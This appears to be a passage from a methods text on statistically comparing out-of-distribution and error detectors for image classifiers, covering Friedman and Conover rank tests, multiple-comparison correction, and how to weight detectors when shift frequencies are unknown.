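With many detectors and datasets, researchers often compare ranks instead of AUROCs, because a gap of 0.01 can mean different things on different datasets. The Friedman test starts by ranking the detectors within each block, a block being one combination of conditions such as a dataset and a training run. If all k detectors were equally good, their average ranks over N blocks would be similar. The test statistic measures how much they differ:

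Q = [12N/(k(k + 1))] × (sum of squared average ranks) − 3N(k + 1)

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier give an example with six scores and 15 blocks, where the task is to find a network's mistakes on CIFAR-10. GEN is a form of entropy, and "learned confidence" comes from a part of the network trained to estimate confidence.

| Score | Average rank |
|---|---|
| GEN | 1.67 |
| Learned confidence | 2.20 |
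| Softmax confidence | 3.07 |
| CTM | 3.93 |
| fDBD | 4.60 |
| Energy | 5.53 |

The squared averages sum to about 84.27, so Q is (180/42) × 84.27 − 315, or about 46.2. A value this large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million trials. The scores therefore differ, but the test doesn't show which ones.

Conover's procedure then compares them in pairs. By its standard formula, two average ranks in this example have to differ by more than about 0.87 to be distinguishable at the 5% level. GEN and learned confidence are tied at the top. Learned confidence is also tied with softmax confidence, just barely, but GEN is not. Because ties don't carry over in this way, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier look for groups in which every pair is tied, and report the leading group instead of one winner. (Their appendix prints a simpler formula, which would require a difference of about 1.34 and would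 tie energy with fDBD. The groups they report match Conover's version.)

Comparing 15 pairs gives 15 chances of finding a false difference. Applying Holm's correction for this to the main results increased the average leading group from 2.8 scores to 5.0. The groups for near-OOD data grew the most, so the evidence for a distinct near-OOD winner is weaker than it appears without the correction. Using FPR@95 instead of AUGRC also produced larger groups, though the AUGRC winner stayed in the leading group in 83% of cases.

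Ranks ignore the size of gaps. In one block of the example, 0.17 separates first place from second and 0.74 separates third from fourth, but each gap counts as one rank. In all ten splits by Szyc and colleagues, the energy score ranked first and the maximum logit second against CIFAR-100, so a rank test would show a clear difference even though their mean AUROCs differ by only 0.0004.

Comparing detectors by rank is most likely to mislead on far-OOD data, where good detectors have similar scores. Suppose detector C beats detector D by 0.001 AUROC on each of 15 far-OOD datasets. The Friedman test gives p ≈ 0.0001, even though no operator would notice the difference. Now add five near-OOD datasets on which D beats C by 0.10. Over all 20 datasets, C is still significantly better by rank (p ≈ 0.025), but D's mean AUROC is 0.024 higher.

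Such results are more common when there are many blocks. *Geometric Stability* (2026), which measures the stability of image models' internal representations, found a significant difference between random seeds (p = 0.014) in a Friedman test over 170 models, although the typical variation was only 0.75%. Reports therefore need to give the gaps themselves, with intervals, alongside a rank test. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that a rank test describes the typical case and can miss a few large losses, so for their recommended shortlists they added a test of the mean difference, which gave the same result.

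### Weights when future shifts are unknown

Past incidents are the natural source of weights, but a log of known incidents gives small shifts too little weight because operators are more likely to have noticed large ones. Estimating the size of the current shift from a batch of inputs doesn't solve the problem either because, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point out, it requires knowing what share of the batch is OOD.

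An operator can sometimes choose between detectors without knowing exactly how common each shift size is. Suppose the operator believes only that larger shifts are no more common than smaller ones. Any weights that fit this belief are a mixture of equal weights on level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, levels 1 to 3, and so on up to all five levels. A's average lead over those sets is 0.070, 0.055, 0.030, 0.0125 and 0.002. All are positive, so A has the higher weighted mean under any such weights, although its lead is negligible if they are nearly equal.

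Another option is to report the mix of shift levels at which the better detector changes. A leads by an average of 0.055 at levels 1 and 2, and B leads by an average of 0.033 at levels 3 to 5. With equal weights within each group, A is the better choice if more than 38% of shifts are at level 1 or 2. An operator may find it easier to judge whether the true share is above or below 38% than to supply five weights.

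If even that is impossible, the operator can choose the detector with the smaller maximum regret, where regret is the amount by which a detector's AUROC falls short of the other's. A is never more than 0.04 behind B, while B is 0.07 behind A at level 1, so the operator would choose A. But this rule gives a loss of 0.04 in AUROC the same weight at every level. If an undetected shift at level 5 does three times as much damage as one at level 1, the weighted regrets are 0.12 for A and 0.07 for B, and the operator would choose B. As with the control charts, the weights have to reflect both the damage from each shift and its frequency.
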